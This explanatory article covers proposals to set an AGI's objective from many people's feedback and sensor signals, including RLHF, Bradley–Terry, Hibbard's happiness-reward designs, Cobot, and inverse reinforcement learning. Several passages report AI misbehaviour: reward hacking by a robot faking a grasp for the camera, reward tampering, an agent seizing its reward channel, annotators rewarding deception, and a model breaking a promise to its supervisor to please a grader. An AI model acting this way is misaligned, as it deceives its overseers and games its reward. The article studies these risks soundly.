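# Defining an AGI's aims by the feedback of many people and by sensor data

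## The idea and the claims it depends on

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Its builders must decide what it will aim at. People usually give a machine an aim by writing down a goal to reach or a quantity to maximise. Some researchers and company leaders have suggested that an AGI instead take its objective from signals that people emit continuously, pooled over a whole population. A *signal* here is anything measurable that a person emits or that a sensor records about them, such as a rating, a click, a smile or a heart rate. The suggestion resembles methods that AI companies already use to train chatbots. It also raises much older questions from economics and philosophy about what a preference is and whether a group of people can have one.

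### Why not write the aims down

In what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, people define the objective and the machine finds actions likely to achieve it. This works for chess, where the rules determine who has won. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that outside such artificial settings, people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective will try to stop anyone from interfering with it. Russell's 2017 lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, illustrate the danger of a misstated objective with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food turned to gold as a result.

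People are much better at recognising good conduct than at specifying it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, attribute this to tacit knowledge. Judgements about what an AI system should say rest on subtle trade-offs that nobody can put into formal terms, though people can usually recognise an acceptable answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A written objective would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what that function should be, but anyone can judge the result by looking in the pan. For some tasks, there is no correct answer to write down. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better.

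Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that judging a result is easier than producing it "for many tasks", but not for all. When the task is to answer a bare yes-or-no question, checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They think judging is easier again if the system must also explain its answer, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

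### Reward, policy and reward model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a number called the *reward* for what it did, and adjusts itself to make the reward as large as possible over time. The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses what to do in each situation. For a simulated one-legged robot learning to do a backflip, the policy determines how hard to drive each joint, given the robot's current position and speed.

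Somebody has to supply the reward. Researchers at OpenAI first spent two hours writing a formula to reward a robot for doing a backflip. The formula multiplied a measure of backward roll by a factor that depended mainly on the robot's height. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot did flip, but much less elegantly than one trained only on a person's judgements.

Christiano and colleagues trained the second robot from a person's judgements instead of a formula. Their program showed the person two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 answers, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and go again. It had practised for about 70 simulated hours, far more than the person could have watched, so the reward in training came from a *reward model*, a learned function that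 predicts how people would score an output. As the policy practised against its predictions, the program picked new pairs of clips for the person to compare and adjusted the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

The person's answers are *feedback*, meaning signals used to judge what an AI system did, whether or not the person meant them as a judgement. Choosing the left-hand clip is a deliberate judgement, but a camera could also record an unintended signal, such as a wince at a bad landing, and a program could use it in the same way. The feedback also had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of it at the start, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies were very long.

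### RLHF in three steps

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) means fitting a reward model to human judgements and then training the system to score well on it. The version that became standard for chatbots comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and proceeded as follows.

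1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers fitted a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts with no person judging the results. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with higher scores.

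In the third step, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues say they fitted the system to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and do not claim to have captured "human values" more broadly.

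Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers have since added stages, algorithms and more varied data. Developers have also begun to collect feedback from the public. Many chat products now have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or show two answers and ask the user to pick one. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that, depending on the product, a company may train on these responses or only use them to compare models.

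### The Bradley–Terry formula

A contractor's ranking contains no numbers, yet the reward model has to produce one for every answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a person picks a over b. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. It rises to about 73% if a scores one point higher than b, 88% if a scores two points higher and 95% if a scores three points higher. Training starts from the choices that people made and searches for the scores that would have made those choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

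Anyone who uses the formula assumes that each answer has a single score that stays the same regardless of who is choosing or what the alternative is. Only the difference between two scores affects the choice. Picking the lower-scoring answer counts as a random error, and such errors become rarer as the difference grows.

It follows that odds multiply. If people favour a over b by three to one, and b over c by three to one, they must favour a over c by nine to one. The formula therefore cannot represent a group that on the whole prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula's assumption about errors, because real raters make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the comparison. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. More basic doubts are whether the formula describes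 how people choose, and whether it should treat disagreement between people as noise.

### From many people's signals to one objective

RLHF is one case of a more general scheme. Suppose an AI system runs the heating in a large office. The people in the building emit signals when they press thermostat buttons, complain, or put on jumpers, and perhaps through wearable devices that record skin temperature. To use these signals, the system needs a *feedback model*, an assumption about how people's wants lead to the signals they emit, for example that people put on jumpers when they want to be warmer. It can then use the signals to estimate a person's *preference*, their ranking of one outcome above another. Preferences come in several kinds, which may disagree. A person may show one preference in their choices, state another when asked, and hold a third after thinking it over.

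The system now has several hundred estimated preferences but only one boiler to control, so it has to combine them. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Averaging everyone's favourite temperature is one such rule and holding a vote between 20 and 22 degrees is another, and the two can give different results. Finally, the system acts to satisfy the rule's output.

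In RLHF the signal is a choice between two answers, and the feedback model is usually the Bradley–Terry formula. The aggregation rule is harder to spot because developers seldom choose one explicitly. They fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, and, as Halpern and colleagues point out, fitting one score to conflicting judgements already determines whose view prevails. A population-wide version for an AGI would keep the same stages but replace a few dozen contractors with millions of people, and it could use smiles and heart rates as signals alongside deliberate choices.

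### The thumbs-up and what it is about

Favourable feedback can play two roles in such a scheme. Take a chatbot with a thumbs-up button, and a user who asks it whether a contract contains a hidden fee. In the first design, *feedback as objective*, the system's aim is to get the thumbs-up. In the second, *feedback as evidence*, the aim is to give the user what they want, which is to find out about the fee, and the thumbs-up is only information about how well the system has done. The two designs usually behave alike, because a correct answer tends to please the user. They can behave differently if a reassuring falsehood would please the user more, or if the system finds a way to press the button itself. Pressing the button counts as success under the first design, but under the second it achieves nothing and makes the feedback less reliable. Russell takes the second view of rewards in general,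 writing that a reward signal "is a human action that provides information about the true reward".

OpenAI's researchers ran into a physical version of the problem in the same project as the backflip. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the person judging it as if it were grasping the object. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

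*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses the idea of feedback as evidence mathematically, as a game between a person and a robot. The person's reward function scores both players, but the robot is not given that function at the start. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts the two designs in a small grid world. The user wants diamonds, but the program's settings wrongly reward rocks. The program can visit the user, who corrects the settings, or change them itself by stepping on certain tiles. A program that maximises the reward it observes will turn on the rewards for both rocks and diamonds and collect both. One that aims at the intended reward, and has information that the user's correction is trustworthy, visits the user first and then collects diamonds.

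RLHF is harder to classify. Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a hidden factor behind a person's judgements, and they say their method could count as a special case of Hadfield-Menell's game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view, because annotators sometimes approve of unhelpful answers that have fooled them, and RLHF then rewards the deception. In the alternative it proposes, an assistant helps a person build a house in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The assistant earns a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block, whatever the person thinks at the time, so it gains nothing by deceiving them. Laidlaw and colleagues seem to be right that RLHF rewards approval, even if its designers meant the judgements as evidence of the hidden reward.

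The designers' intention also does not determine what a system will pursue after training. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleased them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can prove it wrong.

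*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on this point. The researchers took a version of OpenAI's model o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, without safety training, and trained two copies of it further on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the grader's influence grew during training. The experiment forces a conflict that may be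 uncommon in ordinary use, so the result is little evidence of how often a released model would behave this way.

### Five claims

Five claims must be true for people's signals to define an AGI's aims and for the result to be good. A system whose objective is the feedback itself could run even if the first claim were false, because it only has to obtain the signal. But its builders would still be relying on that claim if they expected people to get what they want.

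1. **A system can infer what a person wants from their signals.** This requires a feedback model that is close enough to the truth. Leike and colleagues adopt a version of the claim as the first assumption of their research programme, on the grounds that most people manage to learn what others intend.
2. **The signals track what matters to the person.** That may be a preference they would hold on reflection, or their *welfare*, meaning how well their life goes for them, which can differ from what they choose, say or feel at a given moment.
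3. **Both of these stay true once a capable system acts on the signals.** By then the system's own behaviour is among the causes of the smiles and ratings that it learns from.
4. **Some procedure can combine many people's wants into one objective.** Leike and colleagues leave this question out of their programme, which deals with one system and one user, and Russell lists it among the open problems of his own approach.
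5. **That objective is what the system ought to pursue.** This is a moral claim, and it could be false even if the other four were true. Russell mentions one difficulty that economists have long discussed, which is what to do about the preferences of people who wish others harm.

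## Proposals to take an AI's aims from people's signals

Five proposals made between 2000 and 2025 would take an AI system's aims from people's signals. They can be compared by which signals the system uses, whose they are, how it interprets them, how it combines those of different people, and what it then maximises. Few of the authors cover all of these points. Only Cobot, a chat program from 2000 meant to entertain people in an online chat room, had been built when its creators described it.

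### Happiness as the reward

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted intelligent machines to learn from human happiness. Hibbard (2001) predicted in *Super-intelligent Machines* that such machines would arrive within about 100 years. They would run on the servers behind everyday objects and stay in constant contact with everyone, which would give them access to the whole population's signals.

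Hibbard opposed controlling machines by laws, such as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Laws are ambiguous, so somebody has to judge what they require in each case. Hibbard's *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002) argues that the laws protect nobody if the machines are the judges, and that the complexity of the cases will overwhelm people if they are the judges. Hibbard saw the same weakness in expert systems, programs that follow a fixed set of rules, because the world is too complex for any such set to describe.

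Because intelligent behaviour comes from learning, and learning needs reinforcement, Hibbard put the safeguard in the reinforcement. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the resulting recogniser permanently into a much more capable machine as its source of reward. That machine would become more likely to repeat actions that made people happy and less likely to repeat those that made them unhappy. The recogniser does the same job as the reward model in RLHF, but it works from expressions that people may not intend as judgements.

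The capable machine would learn to predict people's future happiness, as investors' programs learn to predict share prices, and would treat those predictions as reward too. Hibbard was willing to add predictions of health and wealth.

In 2002, Hibbard argued for using people's happiness rather than an expert measure of how well they are doing, because democracy is already based on trusting people to be the best judges of their own interests. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, added that designers could try to write a complex formula for well-being, but that letting each person express their own well-being shows more respect for human freedom.

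Hibbard also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own, since people would understand its thinking too poorly to notice when those interests conflicted with theirs. The machine could still acquire interests that followed from serving people, such as making more accurate predictions. In 2005 he limited even these, saying that a machine should take more computing power only if it predicts that this will produce a net gain in human happiness. People would also have to teach the first machines how to balance one person's happiness against another's, so Hibbard wanted the teachers to be sane and to wish others well.

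### Why Hibbard refused a single average

Hibbard rejected averaging as a way to combine everyone's happiness from the start. Suppose happiness runs from −10 to 10 and three people score 8, 7 and −9, for an average of 2. If the third person dies and is no longer counted, the average rises to 7.5, so a machine that maximises the average would score higher if that person died. In 2001 Hibbard instead offered a comparison with a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention to whichever needs it most. This comparison rules out the average but doesn't supply a definite rule to replace it.

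Hibbard came closer to one in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). The machine would keep counting people after their deaths, at the lowest possible score. In the example, the dead person would now count as −10 and the average would fall slightly, to about 1.7. The machine would also give unhappiness much more weight than happiness, so that it concentrated on people who were doing badly.

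In the 2005 paper, Hibbard went further and drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible if they did not know what position they would hold in society. Hibbard proposed that machines likewise try to raise the happiness of the least happy, which he said would prevent a majority from oppressing a minority.

The two rules protect minorities to different degrees. Suppose nine people each go from 5 points to 6 by oppressing a tenth, who falls from 0 to −5. Simple addition favours the oppression, because the nine gain nine points in total and the tenth loses five. If points below zero count double, the loss becomes ten and outweighs the gain. But if the tenth person fell only to −4, the doubled loss would be eight, and the rule would favour the oppression again. The Rawlsian rule forbids it in both cases, however much the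 nine would gain.

Hibbard noticed a problem with that strictness: the machine might spend all its effort on a person whom nothing could make happier, and have no reason to help anyone else. He said that designers should avoid this, and hoped that a superintelligent machine would be able to help everyone. The dead seem to raise the same problem, since they stay at the bottom of the scale whatever the machine does. *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (Hibbard, 2008) relied on the heavier weighting of unhappiness and did not repeat the Rawlsian rule.

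Hibbard left the weights open as political questions for an informed public to settle, because otherwise the machines would take on the values of their builders, such as profit for companies and military power for governments. The 2008 paper presents the outcome as a social contract under which any mind with much more than normal human intelligence would have to value the long-term life satisfaction of everyone else.

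### A recogniser that people keep correcting

The 2004 paper also changed how the machine would interpret people's expressions. A fixed recogniser would go out of date as the world changed, and intelligent machines would speed up that change. Hibbard replaced it with two simultaneous learning processes. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its classifications. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded when the first detects happiness.

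If a new implant altered the way people's faces move, the first process would begin to misread them, people would disagree with it, and it would learn the new expressions. The second process would then work towards an updated measure of happiness. Hibbard compares this to the way people continually relearn how to read one another. Agreement counts only from those whom the first process already recognises as people, so its current classifications help determine who can correct it. The 2008 version refers more broadly to a general human consensus.

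Hibbard also moved from momentary happiness to long-term satisfaction with life. The 2005 paper cites the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's "paradox of hedonism", which holds that people who chase immediate pleasure do not find happiness. In reinforcement learning, designers set the weight of later rewards with a discount factor, a number below 1 by which the system multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Happiness ten years away counts for about a thousandth of happiness today with a factor of 0.5 a year, and about 90% with a factor of 0.99. Hibbard gave no figure, but wanted the long term to weigh heavily so that machines would not pander to people's immediate pleasures.

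In the mailing-list message *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who had criticised the 2001 design, to address this newer one.

### Cobot and its 254 trainers

Around the time of Hibbard's first proposal, a program called Cobot was already learning from many people's approval. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000) describes how Isbell, Shelton and colleagues ran Cobot in LambdaMOO, an online community with 4,836 active accounts. LambdaMOO was a text-based virtual mansion where people moved between rooms, talked, and typed commands to act out gestures. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people.

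Cobot could already answer users' questions and report statistics about who talked to whom. In May 2000 the researchers also let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, which included staying silent, introducing two users to each other, and commenting on the mood of the room. Four other actions raised sport or politics as a topic, in some cases by quoting the *Boston Globe*. The remaining two started a "roll call", a local game in which someone announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in. The researchers did not try to write rules for when each action was welcome, because such rules would be inaccurate and would become outdated as tastes changed.

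Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. Cobot also counted gestures people already used with one another, such as a hug or a spank, but gave them less weight. It credited all feedback to its most recent unprompted action. This was sometimes a mistake, because users also rewarded it for answering their questions.

Isbell and colleagues combined people's feedback by giving each user a separate learner and having Cobot act on a mixture of the policies for whoever was in the room. They had three reasons. Users differed so much that the program had to account for who was present. A single learner would have had to track which of some 250 people were present, which would have made learning too slow to hold anyone's interest. The researchers also expected a few users to do most of the training and did not want them to dominate. RLHF, by contrast, usually uses one reward model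 for everyone.

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. As the researchers had expected, a few users gave much of the feedback. Only 15 gave it 50 times or more, while 218 gave it 20 times or fewer. One person, "User M", gave 594 of the rewards and punishments, nearly a fifth of the total.

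For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing and kept choosing among its actions roughly evenly. It did learn the tastes of its most dedicated trainers. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot's policy for User M came to choose them 99% of the time. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy for User S chose them 38% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from an even choice. When either of them entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what they liked. A few policies also depended on the circumstances. For example, User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had just been several.

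Even so, the average reward that Cobot received fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues give two explanations: users' tastes changed as they tired of things that had amused them at first, and users stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished. Users M and S, for example, gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned to please them. The researchers concluded that average reward, the standard measure of success in reinforcement learning, was a poor measure of how well Cobot was doing. Any system that relies on volunteered approval would have the same problem, because satisfied people may not send any.

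### Faster signals from the brain

Elon Musk's argument is about how quickly people can tell a machine what they want. His company Neuralink makes a brain implant with electrodes that record the activity of nerve cells. At a company event in August 2020, before anyone had received the implant, Musk said he wanted "the combined will of the people of Earth" to control the future, according to CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of Earth”*. People would do this through a close partnership with AI, made possible by the implant.

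Musk explained the reasoning more fully in 2024, when two people had implants. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he recalls asking years earlier what might prevent the alignment of "collective human will" with AI, and deciding that the main obstacle was people's slow output. Musk puts average output at less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and people communicate fewer than 86,400 words or parts of words in that time. This counts each word as one bit, which is too low, but a better estimate would still be tiny by a computer's standards. Speech also loses information, since a speaker has to compress a thought into a few syllables and the listener has to reconstruct it.

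An AI system might communicate at trillions of bits per second. For such a system, Musk says, dealing with a person would be like talking to a tree. Someone who sincerely wants to make a plant happy may have little idea how, because the plant conveys so little. Phones have a milder form of this problem. They offer to complete words because they have to infer what their owners want from occasional taps.

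Musk thinks implants could raise people's output by a factor of a thousand to a million, or perhaps more, and expects hundreds of millions of people to have them within a couple of decades. He says this may help with AI safety. He grants that slow speech has the advantage of forcing people to pick out what matters most.

Musk is less clear about what the AI would do with all this information. He suggests that people could be a "source of will". He says the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, works largely to satisfy the limbic system, which supplies drives such as hunger and lust. Computers, in his view, already serve as a third layer that works for both, and in a benign future AI might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy. When Fridman objected that people also have more complex motives, and that the will of a group might make an interesting objective for an AGI, Musk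 agreed and mentioned higher-level goals such as understanding the universe. Elsewhere in the interview he names adherence to truth as the most important thing for AI safety. He gives no rule for combining many people's wills into one, so his argument is mainly about whether a system can find out what a person wants.

### An AI that talks to everyone

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested collecting people's values through conversation. *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (Confino, 2024) reports an interview in which he described, as a thought experiment, an AI that talks with every person for a couple of hours about their value system and then accepts that it cannot make everyone happy all the time. According to Confino, Altman hopes the AI could come to understand billions of people deeply and reach a consensus about what general well-being requires.

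Only a machine could conduct so many interviews. Two hours with each of eight billion people would come to 16 billion hours.

Altman favors this plan partly because efforts to make an AI system behave in a particular way had, he said, worked surprisingly well. He thought that if developers could describe what they wanted in enough different cases, they could probably get a system to act accordingly. The conversations are meant to supply those descriptions. The plan does not require anyone to write down a complete objective, which Russell thinks people can rarely do, but it does rely on people being able to explain their values when an AI asks about them.

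Altman may have had the idea some months earlier. Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024) includes a machine-written summary of a session in May of that year. According to the summary, he imagined people expressing their preferences directly to AI systems as a form of governance, with the United Nations possibly helping to develop the framework.

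Altman returned to the idea at the TED conference in April 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked whether he would attend a small summit of ethicists and technologists to agree on safety limits. Altman said he was much more interested in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted as a whole. He said small elite summits had made many such decisions in the past, but AI could talk to everybody on earth and learn their "collective value preference". As an example, he said the restrictions on OpenAI's image generator had reflected the opinions of "the elites in the room". Users wanted fewer restrictions, and OpenAI could not point to any real-world harm, so it relaxed them.

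Anderson replied that the actions of hundreds of millions of people often have consequences that nobody intended and that those people may not foresee. Altman thought the same was true of a hundred people in a room, and hoped that AI could make everyone wiser. If a person asked for something, the AI might ask whether they had considered how it would affect someone else, and then leave the choice to them. The signal would then include what people said after the AI had prompted them to think again, as well as what they already wanted.

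The proposal leaves open whose values count. Altman sometimes refers to OpenAI's users and sometimes to everybody on earth. At the time, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, roughly 6% of the world's population. He also does not say how the AI should decide when people disagree. OpenAI's *Our principles* calls for "democratic processes" in key decisions about AI, which suggests a vote or a deliberative assembly more than a consensus worked out by an AI.

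### Measured results, tuned by satisfaction

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems depend too much on human judgement. In RLHF, a person usually scores an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and argue that it limits what a system can achieve. If the system finds a better strategy than its human rater can appreciate, the rater will mark it down and the system will abandon it.

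"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes using "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of what the system does, rather than from people's judgments made in advance. For example, an expert who reads a cake recipe is judging the cake before it is made, while someone who eats it can report how it tasted. People are thus still a source of reward, along with instruments and records. The many possible signals the paper lists include exam results, profits, likes, hunger, pleasure and pain, and carbon dioxide levels.

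A system that maximised only one of these could not serve as a general assistant, since users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a design with two levels. A neural network takes in the system's interactions with the user and the world, and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might calculate the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If they ask for help learning Spanish, it might use their exam results. The system learns to maximise this number at the lower level, while at the upper level the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and their answers adjust the network.

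The paper gives no formula, but a simple version of the fitness reward might be:

reward = a × steps + b × hours of sleep − c × resting heart rate

The lower level takes the weights a, b and c as given and looks for the advice that produces the highest reward. Suppose that a is too large. The system may discover that urging the user to take long walks late at night raises the step count by more than enough to make up for the lost sleep. The user becomes exhausted and reports being dissatisfied. The upper level then reduces a or increases b, and the lower level looks for better advice under the new weights. In general terms:

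- **Lower level:** find the policy that maximises the reward for the current weights.
- **Upper level:** find the weights whose resulting policy makes the user most satisfied.

The design uses a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of learning, because a person will answer only a limited number of questions while sensors can supply readings all day.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that one may regard the user's feedback as the system's overall objective and the measured quantities as a means of achieving it. But elsewhere they describe the feedback as a way to "identify and correct any misalignment", which suggests that it is evidence of something else the user wants.

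Silver and Sutton also see the feedback as a safety mechanism. A system that learns from experience could notice that its behaviour was causing people concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change course. Their example is the thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up all of Earth's resources. Signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward before that happened, just as people revise the goals they set one another when they see someone gaming the system. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, and that systems acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They expect the slowness of the physical world to give some protection, since even an AI-designed drug needs trials that take time.

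The paper describes an assistant with one user. The assistant's network combines many signals, but all of them serve that user's goal, and the paper does not discuss how to weigh one user's satisfaction against another's. A version for a whole population would also need an aggregation rule.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Signals | From whom | How the system reads them | How it combines people | What it maximises |
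|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard, 2001 | Faces, voices, body language | Everyone | Fixed recogniser of happiness | Values each person; no formula | Present and predicted happiness |
| Hibbard, 2004–2008 | Expressions of happiness | Everyone, with the dead counted as maximally unhappy | Recogniser that people keep correcting | Extra weight on unhappiness; in 2005, priority for the least happy | Long-term life satisfaction |
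| Cobot, 2000 | Reward and punish commands, hugs, spanks | Users of one chat community | As verdicts on its latest unprompted action | One learner per user, mixed for those present | Reward from users over time |
| Musk, 2020 and 2024 | Brain activity | People with implants | Not specified | Not specified | "Collective human will", or perhaps limbic satisfaction |
| Altman, 2024 and 2025 | Long conversations about values | Everyone, or OpenAI's users | AI interprets what people say | A consensus; no rule given | General well-being, or what people collectively want |
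| Silver and Sutton, 2025 | Measured results and reported satisfaction | One user at a time | Network that turns measurements into a reward | Not addressed | The user's satisfaction, by way of the measured reward |

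## How a system can infer what a person wants from feedback

What a person wants is one cause of what they do, so a system that treats feedback as evidence has to work out which wants would best explain what the person did. Researchers call this *value learning*. It always needs a feedback model, because the same click can support opposite conclusions depending on why people click.

### Working backwards from behaviour

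*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would make someone's behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that obtains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, if a driver regularly takes a slow road instead of a quicker one that passes a school, a program might infer that the driver would rather drive for longer than pass the school.

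Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms need the person's complete policy, and the third works from a limited number of observed journeys. With all three, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That produces a single answer, but the person's real motives may not be the ones that give the widest margin.

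The ambiguity does little harm if the system only has to copy someone. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, without recovering the expert's reward. A program that avoids the school for the wrong reason will still drive acceptably on the same roads at the same times. The reason matters when the program faces a choice the driver never made. On a Sunday, it should take the quick road if the driver was worried about children, but not if the driver disliked the speed bumps. An AGI would often face such choices because it could do many things nobody has done before.

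### Almost any signal as a choice

Ng and Russell's method assumes that the person acts optimally, and it uses only one kind of signal. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) relax both restrictions. They treat many kinds of signal as choices from a set of options, and assume that the better an option's result would be for the person, the more likely the person is to pick it. To apply this to a new kind of signal, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour.

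For example, when a person switches a robot off, they choose to have it stay where it is rather than carry on with what it was doing. The robot can conclude that the person preferred it to stay where it was, and in future avoid behaviour like what it was doing before.

The probability of each choice follows a single formula:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′)

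Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c leads to, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is 0, they choose at random. As β grows, they make fewer mistakes, and in the limit each choice shows for certain that no other option was better. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Signal | What the person chose from | What each option stands for |
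|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two routes that the robot could take | The route itself |
| Demonstration | Every route they could have shown | The route itself |
| Correction | Every way of pushing the robot's arm | The planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on |
| Command | Every instruction they could have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |
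| Reward or punishment | Approval or disapproval | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The human behaviour that would have led to that state |

A signal is often informative because of what the person could have said or done instead. A robot that stands still has obeyed the command "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Similarly, if a carpet lies on the shortest way across a room and shows no footprints, people must have been walking round it.

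The number of alternatives a person rejects affects how much the system learns from their choice. Suppose a robot can cross a room by four routes, one going round a rug and three going over it. The system starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that going round is better by one point and that going over is better by one point. If the person compares one route of each kind and picks the way round, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 73%. If they instead demonstrate the way round, choosing from all four routes, it rises to 81%, because they rejected three alternatives rather than one.

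A system can combine different signals by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each depends on the person's wants and not on the other signals. It can also work out which kind of feedback would be most informative. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Someone who reaches for the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm probably thinks the robot is doing something seriously wrong.

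This method is weak where the system cannot observe the options a person chose from, which is most of the time. If a person shows it a route and it wrongly assumes they knew of a better one, it will draw the wrong conclusion from their choice. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. They also accept that some signals will not fit the formula. Heart rate seems to be one, since people do not choose it from a set of alternatives, so a system that used it would need a different kind of feedback model.

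### Updating on a choice, and the effect of habit

A system can use Bayes' rule to learn from a person's choices. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis about what the person wants by the probability of the person's choice if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose an office worker has two thermostat buttons, for 20 and 22 degrees. The heating system considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, the worker likes 22 degrees better by one point, and under the second they like 20 degrees better by one point. The system assumes that they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The worker presses 22. The first hypothesis gave this a probability of 0.73 and the second 0.27, so the system's belief in the first is now:

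(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

Each further press of the same button multiplies the odds by about 2.7. After three presses the odds are about 20 to 1, so the system assigns the first hypothesis a probability of 0.95.

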